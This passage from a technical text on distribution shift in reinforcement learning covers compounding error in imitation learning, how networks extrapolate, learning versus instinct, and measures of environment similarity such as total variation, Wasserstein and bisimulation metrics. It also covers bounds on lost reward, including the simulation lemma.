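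The loss is smaller when mistakes are spread evenly over the run. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the probability of a first mistake at step t as ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy never recovers from that mistake, the expected loss for ε = 0.01 and T = 100 is about 37 steps. The loss is smaller still if the policy can recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a case where one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. If the policy also has error rate ε in the states it visits itself, its loss is at most uTε. The table compares these cases for ε = 0.01 and u = 5.

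| Steps T | Worst case: εT², at most T | Even mistakes, no recovery | Recoverable mistakes: at most uTε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 901 | 50 |

A policy's own mistakes can take it to unfamiliar states even when the environment stays the same. A distribution shift can start this process by making the first mistake more likely. If a shift raises the error rate from 0.1% to 1% per step and the policy never recovers from a mistake, the expected loss over 100 steps rises from about 5 to 37.

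*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that lost reward can grow more slowly than quadratically when behaviour cloning minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's actions. The result assumes that the expert is deterministic, that the same policy applies at every step and that the learner could in principle represent the expert exactly. Under these assumptions, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total lost reward below a fixed level grows in proportion to T, the number of steps in a run, whereas the older analysis required T². In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with the reward scaled so that its maximum didn't depend on the length of the run, longer runs did not increase the lost reward. For experts that act partly at random, the paper proves that quadratic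 growth can be unavoidable without further conditions.

Error can grow much faster when actions are continuous, like the force of a motor. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that it can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away on their own. The proof uses two systems with different experts. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly, and a smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well must destabilise one of them.

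In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands initially led to larger errors than the learned policies did, but these errors didn't accumulate, and doing nothing eventually outperformed every learned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's corrections keep the system stable.

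Most modern robot policies use action chunking, in which the robot predicts several actions at once and carries them out before predicting again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) found that chunking reduces compounding error, but on 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an older observation did as well or better. Neither result shows that robots recover from mistakes. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested recovery by adding a small error to an action and measuring whether its effect grew or shrank. The effect did not shrink consistently, whether the robot continued its planned actions or planned again. Goyal concludes that robots need explicit training on the kinds of deviation they must recover from.

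### Neural networks far from their data

When a trained policy reaches an unfamiliar state, its action depends on how the network extrapolates. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces, and beyond the training data it continues the last piece indefinitely. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network trained on x² for values between −3 and 3. The slope at 3 is 6, so the network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. That line gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 1,191 instead of 40,000 at x = 200.

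Networks built from other units make different errors. In the same task, the output of a network of sigmoid units, which level off, approached constants of about 20 and 23 on the two sides. But a ReLU network trained on |x|, which consists of two straight lines, extrapolates with almost no error if the training data include the corner at zero. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a network extrapolates correctly when it can represent the true function exactly and the data are enough to identify that function.

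Networks with many inputs, such as the pixels of an image, often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that these networks' outputs tend to move toward a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is usually close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a network that assigns probabilities to classes, this guess is the frequency of each class in the training data. The pattern appeared in eight datasets of images and text, with different architectures and loss functions. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as images altered to fool the network.

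They trace the pattern to how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds a fixed number, the bias. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well with the weights than familiar ones do, so their signals shrink from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the biases. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant guess.

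As inputs become less familiar, a trained network's output drifts toward a constant, which is the closest such networks come to a lookup table's default action. The return depends on what that constant is. Kang and colleagues gave an agent 1 point for classifying an image correctly, −4 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network trained to predict the reward of each option therefore drifts toward −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the agent abstains more often as the images become less familiar. An ordinary classifier's output also drifts toward a constant, but it never learned to abstain, so it still has to name a class and earns −3.5 on average if its answers are no better than chance.

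The two agents earned similar rewards on familiar images, and the gap between their rewards widened as the shift grew. But each image was a separate decision, and Kang and colleagues leave tasks with many steps to future work. In such tasks, a constant action isn't necessarily cautious, since a driver who holds the steering wheel still will leave the road at the next bend.

### When learning beats instinct

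A system that learns during its life can correct a bad assumption, but it needs time to find out what works. Biologists therefore distinguish change between generations from change within a lifetime.

An animal visits flowers n times in its life. At each visit it chooses between a red flower and a blue one, and only one colour contains nectar. The colour stays the same throughout a lifetime, but it may differ between generations, and red is right in a fraction q of them. An animal that always chooses red by instinct finds nectar nq times on average. A learner guesses on its first visit and knows the answer from then on, so it succeeds n − ½ times. Learning is better when

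q < 1 − 1/(2n).

With 20 visits, instinct does better than learning only if red is right in more than 97.5% of generations. With one visit, instinct does better whenever red is right in more than half of generations, because the learner has no chance to use what it learns. The same limit applies in some real traps. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that learning can't help when an animal has only one opportunity to respond in its life cycle.

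Learning also loses its advantage if the environment changes too quickly within a lifetime. Suppose the nectar moves at random before every visit and is in the red flower 80% of the time. Over 20 visits, an instinct to choose red succeeds 16 times on average. A learner that always chooses the colour that last held nectar is right with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 after its first guess, which gives about 13 successes. A learner that counted how often each colour held nectar would do better, but on average it still couldn't beat an instinct that chose red from the start.

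Experiments on fruit flies support part of this theory. *Origins of Knowledge* describes how Dunlap and Stephens paired an unpleasant taste with either a colour or an odour over dozens of generations of flies. Their results supported the hypothesis that the reliability of a cue over a species' history shapes what its members learn easily. Evolution therefore also determines what an animal is prepared to learn, so instinct and learning are not strict alternatives.

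Learning ability can evolve quickly. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports an experiment on a parasitic wasp. Females laid their eggs in hosts on a yellow or a blue background, and a day later they chose between the yellow and blue ends of a tube. The experimenters bred only from females that chose the colour they had been trained on. After ten generations, learning had improved significantly in all four selected lines, while four control lines showed no consistent change. Because the experimenters selected directly for learning, the result doesn't show how often natural conditions would favour it.

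### Slow, fast and abrupt drift

The same trade-off applies to machines. Consider a machine whose best setting starts at 0 and may move over 100 steps. It earns 1 per step at the best setting and loses 0.1 for each unit of error, down to a minimum of 0. Three controllers can run it:

- The hard-wired controller always uses the setting 0.
- The frozen controller reads the best setting from a sensor. It learned to do this for settings from 0 to 10, and it stays at 10 when the sensor shows anything higher.
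- The adapting controller has no sensor. It starts at 0, finds out after each step which way it was wrong, and moves by at most one unit. Its learning costs 0.05 per step.

| Movement of the best setting | Hard-wired | Frozen | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Slow: 0.1 per step | 49.5 | 100 | 94 |
| Fast: 2 per step | 2.0 | 7.0 | −1.4 |
| Abrupt: jumps to 20 before the first step | 0 | 0 | 79.5 |

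Under slow drift, the frozen controller does best because the best setting stays within the range it trained on. Under fast drift, all three controllers fail. The adapting controller does worst because it falls further behind at every step and learning still reduces its reward. After an abrupt jump, the adapting controller earns no reward for 11 steps, then recovers because the new setting doesn't change.

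This recovery depends on informative feedback. If the adapting controller received only its reward, it would get 0 at its starting point and at every nearby setting, so the reward would not indicate which way to move. The controller also could not recover if the first large error destroyed the machine.

A population under natural selection behaves like a slow version of the adapting controller, because each animal's instincts are fixed but the average instinct changes over generations. *Causes of maladaptation* lists reasons such a population may lag behind its environment. The change may be too large, too abrupt or still going on, or the population may lack useful genetic variation. Adaptation can also require so many deaths that the population shrinks, which the controller example leaves out.

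Designers can try to prepare a frozen model for drift. TabPFN is a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and its developers trained one version on artificial data from processes that change over time. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested this version in *When to Trust a PFN*. On a benchmark of 14 datasets, every shift that harmed the ordinary model also harmed this version, and the special training made results measurably worse on three datasets. They warn that relying on such preparation is risky when the real shift differs from the kinds the designers anticipated.

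## Ways to measure the similarity of environments

Every new environment lowers overlap equally, so a hospital with slightly wider corridors than the training hospitals lowers it as much as a warehouse does. Some finer measures compare the training and deployment distributions, and others compare the rewards and dynamics of two individual environments.

### Total variation

Consider a delivery robot that meets three kinds of floor:

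| Floor | Friction | Probability in training (D₀) | Probability in deployment (D₁) | Ratio D₁/D₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Damp | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 4.4 |
| Wet | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences in probability:

TV(D₀, D₁) = ½ Σ |D₀(M) − D₁(M)|.

The total variation between the training and deployment floors is ½ × (0.40 + 0.31 + 0.09) = 0.40. Their overlap is 0.50 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.60, and total variation and overlap always add up to 1. In *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, Gibbs and Su (2002) equivalently define total variation as the largest gap between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. Here the gap is largest for a dry floor, which has probability 0.90 in training and 0.50 in deployment.

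Like overlap, total variation can't distinguish a shift from its reverse. It also gives little weight to rare environments. Wet floors became ten times more common but contribute only 0.045 of the total variation of 0.40.

### The density ratio and Kullback–Leibler divergence

The density ratio w(M) = D₁(M)/D₀(M) is how many times more common an environment M is in deployment than in training. It measures coverage in more detail than the probability c used earlier, which only reflects whether each environment occurred in training. All three floors did, so c is 1, but wet floors have a density ratio of 10. They made up about 10 of every 1,000 training runs and will make up about 100 of every 1,000 deployment runs. The ratio is infinite for an environment that occurs in deployment but never occurred in training.

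The ratio also converts training results into a forecast for deployment. Suppose the robot's return is 100 on dry floors, 80 on damp ones and 20 on wet ones. Its average return in training is 97.4. Multiplying each training run's return by the ratio for its floor and averaging the results gives an expected return of 84 in deployment. The accuracy of this forecast depends on the data from floors with high ratios, and the robot has only ten runs on wet floors.

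Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over deployment:

KL(D₁ ‖ D₀) = Σ D₁(M) ln(D₁(M)/D₀(M)).

For the floors, KL(D₁ ‖ D₀) is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.09) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) = 0.53, while KL(D₀ ‖ D₁) is 0.37. This asymmetry is useful because coverage is asymmetric too. KL(D₁ ‖ D₀) is ln 10, or about 2.3, when training covers ten environments equally and deployment uses one of them, but it is infinite when training covers one and deployment uses all ten.

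KL(D₁ ‖ D₀) is infinite if deployment includes even one environment that never occurs in training, however rare that environment is. If one deployment floor in a million were icy and no training floor were, total variation would rise by at most a millionth, but the divergence would go from 0.53 to infinity. KL divergence is convenient for environments with many features. If the features vary independently, as the floor and the lighting might, the divergence for the whole environment is the sum of the divergences for each feature, as Gibbs and Su note.

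Many measures are averages, over the training distribution, of a function of the density ratio w. The function |w − 1|/2 gives total variation, w ln w gives KL divergence, and (w − 1)² gives chi-squared distance. These measures differ in how much weight they give to large ratios. In the example, wet floors account for 11% of the total variation but 39% of the chi-squared distance, which is 2.06. None of these measures uses the friction values in the table, so every result would be the same if the rare floor had been almost as dry as the common one.

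### Wasserstein distance

The 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁, takes account of how far apart the environments are. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) explains it as a shipping problem, in which one distribution is a supply of probability and the other is a demand for it. Each shipment from x to y adds to a plan's total the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance d(x, y). W₁ is the smallest total of any plan that meets the whole demand.

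If the distance between two floors is their difference in friction, the optimal transport plan moves 0.40 of the probability from dry to damp and 0.09 from damp to wet. Each move covers a distance of 0.2, so W₁ = 0.49 × 0.2 = 0.098.

The Wasserstein distance differs most clearly from total variation when the distributions don't overlap. Suppose a robot's goal was always at the same point in training and is always one centimetre to the right in deployment. The two distributions don't overlap, so total variation is 1 and KL divergence is infinite. If the goal moves by one metre instead, both measures stay the same, but the Wasserstein distance rises from 0.01 metres to 1 metre.

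W₁ can also be defined as the largest gap between the averages of any function f under the two distributions, provided that f changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives the example of one distribution at 0 and another at 10, where f(x) = −x gives the largest possible gap, 10. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) defines total variation in the same form, but there f can be any function that equals 1 on some set and 0 elsewhere. Such a function can drop from 1 to 0 between the old goal and a new one a centimetre away, while a function permitted for W₁ can change by at most 0.01 over that centimetre if distance is measured in metres.

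The same contrast appears when the goals are spread out. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), a paper on generating images, uses the example of points distributed evenly along two parallel line segments. According to *GAIT* (2019), if one segment is shifted sideways from the other by φ, the KL divergence is infinite in both directions unless φ is 0, while the Wasserstein distance is the size of the shift.

The two measures can rank shifts in opposite orders. If every goal moves by one centimetre, total variation is 1 and W₁ is 0.01 metres. If 1% of goals move by ten metres and the rest don't move, total variation is 0.01 and W₁ is 0.1 metres. In an example from Gibbs and Su, a point moves a distance n with probability 1/n and otherwise stays at zero. As n grows, total variation shrinks toward zero, while W₁ is always 1.

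The Wasserstein distance W₁ depends on a choice of distance between environments, which is sometimes difficult to make. Two goals on opposite sides of a wall may be 20 centimetres apart in a straight line but 15 metres apart for a robot that has to use the door. The units also matter, since a W₁ of 0.01 in metres becomes 1 in centimetres. If we set the distance between any two different environments to 1, W₁ equals total variation, as Ferns and colleagues note.

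### Estimates from samples

Engineers rarely know D₀ and D₁, but they often have samples from both, such as sensor readings from training and from the first week of deployment. Suppose three friction readings from training are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and three from deployment are 0.60, 0.72 and 0.78. No value appears in both lists, so the total variation between the samples is 1. It would probably be 1 even if the environment had not changed, because readings with many decimal places rarely repeat. Grouping the readings into bins avoids this, but the result then depends on the bin width.

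The Wasserstein distance between two equal-sized samples of a single quantity is the average gap between their readings when both lists are sorted and paired in order. If the gaps are 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, the estimate is 0.05. With many quantities, pairing the readings is a harder optimisation problem, and an accurate estimate can require impractically many samples.

A kernel gives another estimate that works directly on samples. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that scores how similar two readings are, for example from 1 for identical readings down to 0 for very different ones. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within each distribution with similarity between them:

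MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from training, and y and y′ are independent draws from deployment. For a goal that moves from one fixed point to another, this reduces to 2 − 2k(x, y). A common kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets the distance over which similarity fades. With ℓ = 10 centimetres, MMD is 0.10 for a move of one centimetre and 1.41 for a move of one metre. For a move of ten metres it is still 1.41, because the similarity was already almost zero at one metre. At short range this distance grows with the size of the move, as Wasserstein distance does, and at long range it levels off, as total variation does.

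A third approach is to train a classifier to tell training samples from deployment samples. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. In the floor example, the best rule is to guess "deployment" whenever the floor is damp or wet. This is right for 90% of training floors and 50% of deployment floors. The average is 70%, which corresponds to a TV of 0.40. A classifier that outputs probabilities also estimates the density ratio. On a wet floor, an ideal classifier gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour of deployment, which equals the density ratio. A weaker classifier tends to underestimate the distance, so an accuracy near 50% may mean either that the distributions are similar or that the classifier is poor.

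*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) relates KL divergence to the logarithmic loss of the best classifier for telling two distributions apart. That loss determines the sum of the KL divergences from each distribution to an equal mixture of both. The sum is always finite because the mixture includes everything that either distribution contains. It reaches its maximum of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, whenever the distributions don't overlap. Without overlap, the sum is therefore the same whether a goal moves by a centimetre or a metre.

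### Physical parameters and one-step differences

Comparing distributions of environments by Wasserstein distance requires a distance between individual environments. For the floors, we used the difference in friction. *A taxonomy for similarity metrics between Markov decision processes* (García, Visús and Fernández, 2022) surveys more general measures and sorts them into two groups. Model-based measures compare the parts of two MDPs, such as their transitions and rewards. Performance-based measures compare what agents learn in each MDP, or how much an agent gains in one by reusing what it learned in the other. The gain from reuse is arguably the best measure of similarity, but it is usually known too late to help decide whether to reuse a policy.

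The model-based comparison that needs the least computation uses the physical parameters of the two environments. Suppose a robot was trained with a friction of 0.8 and a load of 10 kilograms, and now works with a friction of 0.6 and a load of 12 kilograms. The straight-line distance between the two settings is √(0.2² + 2²) = 2.01, almost all of it due to the load. Measuring the load in grams would raise the distance to 2,000. Dividing each difference by the width of that parameter's training range removes the units. If the training ranges were 0.8 wide for friction and 4 kilograms wide for load, the scaled differences are 0.25 and 0.5, and the distance is 0.56.

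Such a distance needs no policy or test runs, but it assumes that changing any feature by the same fraction of its range matters equally. It can also include features that aren't physical. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021), an earlier version of the same survey, suggests comparing Pac-Man games by the number of ghosts, the ghosts' behaviour and the type of maze.

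When two environments have the same states and actions, we can compare their rules directly. One number is the largest difference in reward, and another is the largest total variation between transition kernels, in both cases over all states and actions:

ε_R = max |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s, a)|

ε_P = max TV(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | s, a)).

The earlier machine with a "fast" and a "careful" mode never failed in training, but in deployment "fast" fails with probability 0.01 per step. The rewards haven't changed, so ε_R = 0. The probability that a working machine keeps working after a "fast" step falls from 1 to 0.99, so ε_P = 0.01. Although ε_P is small, the return of "fast" halved because the risk of failure accumulates over many steps, while ε_P measures the change in only one.

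The maximum can also exaggerate a difference. ε_P is the same when one cell in a grid of 100 becomes slippery as when all 100 do, even if no sensible route crosses that one cell. Total variation can exaggerate small physical changes too. If a command that used to move a robot's arm to exactly 30.0 centimetres now moves it to exactly 30.1, the total variation is 1. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) instead measures shifts in transition kernels and starting states between training and deployment by the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is one millimetre in the arm example.

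Doubling every reward changes ε_R but doesn't change which policy is best. García and colleagues describe a measure called EPIC that removes differences like this by converting both reward functions to a standard form, then measures how well they correlate over a set of transitions. A weakness of EPIC is that this set includes transitions that can never happen, and later versions restrict it to feasible ones.

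### Bisimulation metrics

A bisimulation metric extends a one-step comparison of states to all later steps. It builds on an exact equivalence, in which two states are bisimilar if each action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. Ferns and colleagues consider this too strict for practical use, since the slightest error in an estimated probability can make equivalent states count as different. They replace it with a distance that grows gradually as the states' rewards and transition probabilities diverge.

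For a state s in one environment and a state s′ in another with the same actions, a common form of this distance is

d(s, s′) = max over a of [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γW₁(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | s′, a); d) ].

The distance is the difference in immediate reward plus the discounted Wasserstein distance between the next states, for the action that makes this total largest. The definition is recursive because W₁ is computed using d as the distance between next states. The standard solution is to start with d = 0 everywhere and apply the equation repeatedly until the values converge.

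Suppose the first environment is the machine in training and the second is the machine in deployment, with a failure rate of 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The reward for a working machine is 1 in fast mode and 0.8 in careful mode, and the reward for a broken machine is 0.

1. In the first round, all distances between next states are still 0, so only the rewards count. Two working machines earn the same, so their distance is 0. A working machine in training and a broken one in deployment differ by 1 in fast mode, so their distance is 1.
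2. In the second round, the next states count too. After one fast step, the machine in training is certain to work, while the one in deployment has a 0.01 probability of being broken. Moving that probability costs 0.01 × 1, so the distance between two working machines becomes 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The distance between a working machine and a broken one becomes 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99.

| Round | Working in training, working in deployment | Working in training, broken in deployment |
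|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0099 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 2.97 |
| Limit | 49.7 | 100 |

In the limit, the distance in the first column, x, and the distance in the second, y, satisfy y = 1 + 0.99y and x = 0.99(0.99x + 0.01y), so y = 100 and x = 49.7. In this simple case, x equals the fall in the return of "fast", from 100 to 50.3. The one-step difference of 0.01 produces a distance about half as large as the maximum possible.

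The calculation can be slow. With γ = 0.99, the distances need 459 rounds to come within 1% of the maximum, and each round requires solving a separate shipping problem for every pair of states and every action. Ferns and colleagues also tested a shortcut that replaces the Wasserstein distance with a form of total variation. On a five-by-five grid, it ran 100 to 10,000 times faster. They then merged states whose distance fell below a tolerance. When future rewards counted heavily, the shortcut went abruptly from merging almost nothing to merging every state, so it did little to identify which states were nearly alike.

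Researchers first developed these metrics for states within one MDP. In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) prove that a version for two MDPs still behaves like a distance. It is symmetric, it is 0 between a state and itself in the same MDP, and the direct distance between two states is never more than the total distance through a state in a third MDP. Their version also matches each action with the most similar action in the other environment, even if the two have different names. Swapping a robot's left and right commands can therefore leave this distance at zero, even though a frozen policy would turn the wrong way. The equation above compares actions with the same name, so it would give a positive distance.

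A distance between whole environments must combine the distances between their states. One option is the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any state to its nearest counterpart in the other environment. Another is to solve an optimal transport problem over all the states. García and colleagues report that, in transfer experiments by Song and colleagues, the transport distance filtered out source tasks that would have harmed learning, but the Hausdorff distance did not.

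If the transition probabilities are unknown, we can estimate them by counting observed transitions and then calculate the metric from the estimates. Tao and colleagues derive how many transitions, K, are enough for each state and action:

K ≥ ln(2/α) · γ²R²|S|² / (2ε²(1 − γ)⁴).

Here R is the largest reward, |S| the number of states, ε the permitted error and α the permitted probability of exceeding it. For the two-state machine, with an error of 10 on a scale of 100 and α = 0.05, the formula gives about 7.2 million. With γ = 0.9 and an error that is again a tenth of the scale, it gives about 60,000. These are worst-case guarantees, and much less data may be enough in practice.

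The same researchers tested the metric on a real wireless network that served a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. They built hundreds of simulators from data on the network, trained an agent in each and ran the resulting policies on the real network. A policy's regret increased roughly linearly with its simulator's distance from the network. A distance based on one-step total variation showed a similar trend but separated good simulators from bad ones less clearly. This is evidence that comparing environments over many steps helps, though it comes from one network and one kind of task.

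### Distances for a particular policy

The bisimulation metric considers every action, including those that the policy in use would never take. Replacing the maximum over actions with the policy's own choices gives a policy-dependent version:

d_π(s, s′) = |R₁^π(s) − R₂^π(s′)| + γW₁(P₁^π(· | s), P₂^π(· | s′); d_π),

where R^π and P^π are the expected reward and the next-state probabilities when the agent follows π. For two working machines, this distance is 49.7 if the policy always runs fast and 0 if it always runs carefully. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) presents this version as background to its work on language-model agents, because it brings together states that lead to similar rewards even if they look very different.

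*State similarity metrics in reinforcement learning* (Kastner, 2022) analyses the MICo distance, which is related to these metrics but easier to estimate from samples. It avoids the shipping problem by drawing the two next states independently and averaging their distance. As a result, a state can have a positive distance from itself. If a state leads with equal probability to two next states that are 1 apart, two independent draws differ half the time, so their average distance is 0.5.

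A simpler approach is to average the one-step differences over the states and actions that the policy visits. For the machine, the average total variation is 0 under "careful". Under "fast", it is 0.01 if we count visits in training, where the machine always works. If we count visits in deployment, with later steps discounted, it is about 0.005, because the machine is broken for roughly half of the discounted time and a broken machine behaves the same in both environments. The measure isn't symmetric, because the result depends on which environment's visits we count.

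Compliance, another measure in the survey by García and colleagues, is the average probability that the training environment would have produced the transitions and rewards recorded in deployment. For a working machine in fast mode, 99% of deployment transitions have probability 1 in training and the other 1% have probability 0, so compliance is 0.99. Compliance resembles coverage, but randomness lowers it even when the environment has not changed. For example, an environment that always moves to one of two equally likely states has a compliance of 0.5 with itself.

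Measuring the similarity of environments by the actions good policies take can give a different result from measuring it by the rewards they earn. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions*, by Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues, shows two levels of the Procgen game Climber with nearly identical underlying states and expected returns. But the same trained policy took very different actions in them, with an average total variation of 0.44 between its action probabilities. In a jumping game with a constant reward, comparing actions was more informative than comparing returns.

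Visús and colleagues conclude that probably no measure is best for all problems. The first six measures in the table compare distributions over environments, which don't depend on the policy. If the samples are instead states or observations from the agent's own runs, the same measures depend on the policy.

| Measure | Symmetric? | Needs a metric? | Depends on the policy? | Can be estimated from samples? |
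|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, overlap | Yes | No | No | Directly if there are few distinct values, otherwise with bins or a classifier |
| KL divergence | No | No | No | With an estimate of the density ratio |
| Density ratio | No | No | No | With a classifier |
| 1-Wasserstein | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but with many dimensions it needs a lot of data |
| Kernel distance (MMD) | Yes | No, but needs a kernel | No | Yes |
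| Classifier accuracy | Yes, with equal samples | No | No | Yes |
| Physical parameters | Yes | Yes, including a scale for each parameter | No | Yes, if the parameters are measurable |
| Largest one-step difference | Yes | Only in its Wasserstein form | No | Only with data on every state and action |
| Bisimulation metric | Yes | No, it builds its own | Only in its policy-dependent version | Yes, usually through an estimated model |
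| Differences weighted by visits | No | Only in its Wasserstein form | Yes | Yes, with data from both environments on the visited states and actions |

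## From a distance to a bound on lost reward

If a policy's return lies between 0 and Vmax in every environment, a small shift in the mix of environments can only cost it a small part of that range. Moving from D₀ to D₁ takes probability away from some environments and gives the same amount to others, and this amount is the total variation distance. In the worst case, the policy earns Vmax in every environment that becomes rarer and 0 in every environment that becomes more common. Therefore

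|J(π; D₁) − J(π; D₀)| ≤ Vmax · TV(D₀, D₁).

This is the mixture bound. *Dynamic Treatment on Networks* (2026) gives the same inequality for the average of any function with values between 0 and a fixed maximum.

For the delivery robot on dry, damp and wet floors, Vmax is 100 and the total variation is 0.40, so the expected return can change by at most 40. It falls by only 13.4, from 97.4 to 84, because most of the shifted probability goes to damp floors, where the robot still earns 80.

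The bound still holds if Vmax is replaced by the gap between the policy's highest and lowest returns, and it then also covers negative returns. In the example of sound and fragile machines, always running fast earns 100 on a sound machine and 9.2 on a fragile one, and the total variation is 0.35. The bound is therefore 90.8 × 0.35 = 31.8, which equals the drop in average return.

While the overlap argument gave an upper limit on return in deployment, the mixture bound gives a lower limit, J(π; D₀) − Vmax · TV. This bound requires no assumption about how the policy behaves in new environments.

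### Density ratios and regret

The mixture bound treats a shift and its reverse alike. The density ratio w = D₁/D₀ gives a limit that depends on coverage. The ratio converts average regret from training to deployment just as it converts average return, and regret is never negative, so

E[regret under D₁] = E[w · regret under D₀] ≤ w_max · E[regret under D₀],

where w_max is the largest ratio.

A policy that always runs fast has no regret on sound machines and a regret of 70.8 on fragile ones, compared with the best policy for each type. Its average regret in training, where 5% of machines are fragile, is 3.5. Fragile machines are eight times as common in deployment, so the average regret there is at most eight times as large, or 28.3. The actual regret equals this limit because all of it comes from fragile machines, which have the highest ratio of deployment frequency to training frequency.

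This bound can be much tighter than the mixture bound. In the earlier example, where training covers ten environments equally and deployment uses only one, the mixture bound allows a loss of 90 out of 100. But w_max is 10, so regret in deployment is at most ten times regret in training, and a policy with no regret in training has none in deployment. In the reverse case, where training uses one environment and deployment covers all ten, w_max is infinite and the density ratio gives no limit.

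*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses a coverage constant in a similar way. It bounds the difference between a policy's true return and its return in a learned simulator by a measure of the simulator's error multiplied by this constant.

One rare environment can make w_max very large. Suppose an environment's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the policy has a regret of 1 everywhere. The ratio for that environment is 100, so the bound allows a regret of 100 when the true figure is still 1. Chi-squared distance, written χ², gives a better limit here:

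E[regret under D₁] ≤ √((1 + χ²) · E[regret² under D₀]).

In this example χ² is 0.98 and the limit is 1.4.

### The simulation lemma

These bounds are of little use when the rules of a single environment change. If we treat the machine in training and the machine in deployment as two environments, the total variation distance between them is 1, so the mixture bound does not rule out losing all the reward.

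*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) applies the mixture bound to complete runs instead. In a run of 100 steps without discounting, with a failure probability of δ = 0.01 per step in fast mode, the machine fails before its last step with probability 0.63. This is also the total variation between training runs and deployment runs, so the loss is at most 63. The actual loss is 36.6, because a machine that fails halfway through has already earned half the reward.

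Engineers rarely know the total variation between complete runs. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives a limit based on one-step differences. It compares one policy in two environments with the same states and actions. Let V₁(s) and V₂(s) be the policy's expected returns from state s in the two environments, and let rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. As before, ε_R is the largest difference in reward and ε_P is the largest total variation between transition kernels. The proof has four steps:

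1. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state: V₁(s) = R₁(s) + γ Σ P₁(s′ | s)V₁(s′), and likewise for V₂. Here R and P already include the policy's choice of action.
2. Subtract one equation from the other, then add and subtract γ Σ P₂(s′ | s)V₁(s′). The difference V₁(s) − V₂(s) splits into three parts: the difference in reward, the effect of different transitions on the same values, γ Σ (P₁ − P₂)V₁, and the effect of different values after the same transitions, γ Σ P₂(V₁ − V₂).
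3. The reward part is at most ε_R. All values lie between 0 and Rmax/(1 − γ), so by the mixture bound the transition part is at most γε_P·Rmax/(1 − γ). If Δ is the largest difference in value at any state, the remaining part is at most γΔ.
4. Therefore Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_P·Rmax/(1 − γ) + γΔ. Solving for Δ gives

|V₁(s) − V₂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_P·Rmax/(1 − γ)².

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), appears twice in the transition term because a changed transition can lose the agent the reward of all later steps, and such a change can happen at every step. In a run of H steps, a change at the first step can affect H − 1 later rewards, a change at the second can affect H − 2, and so on. The transition term is therefore ε_P·H(H − 1)/2 when Rmax is 1. The possible loss from copying an expert grows with the square of the run's length for the same reason.

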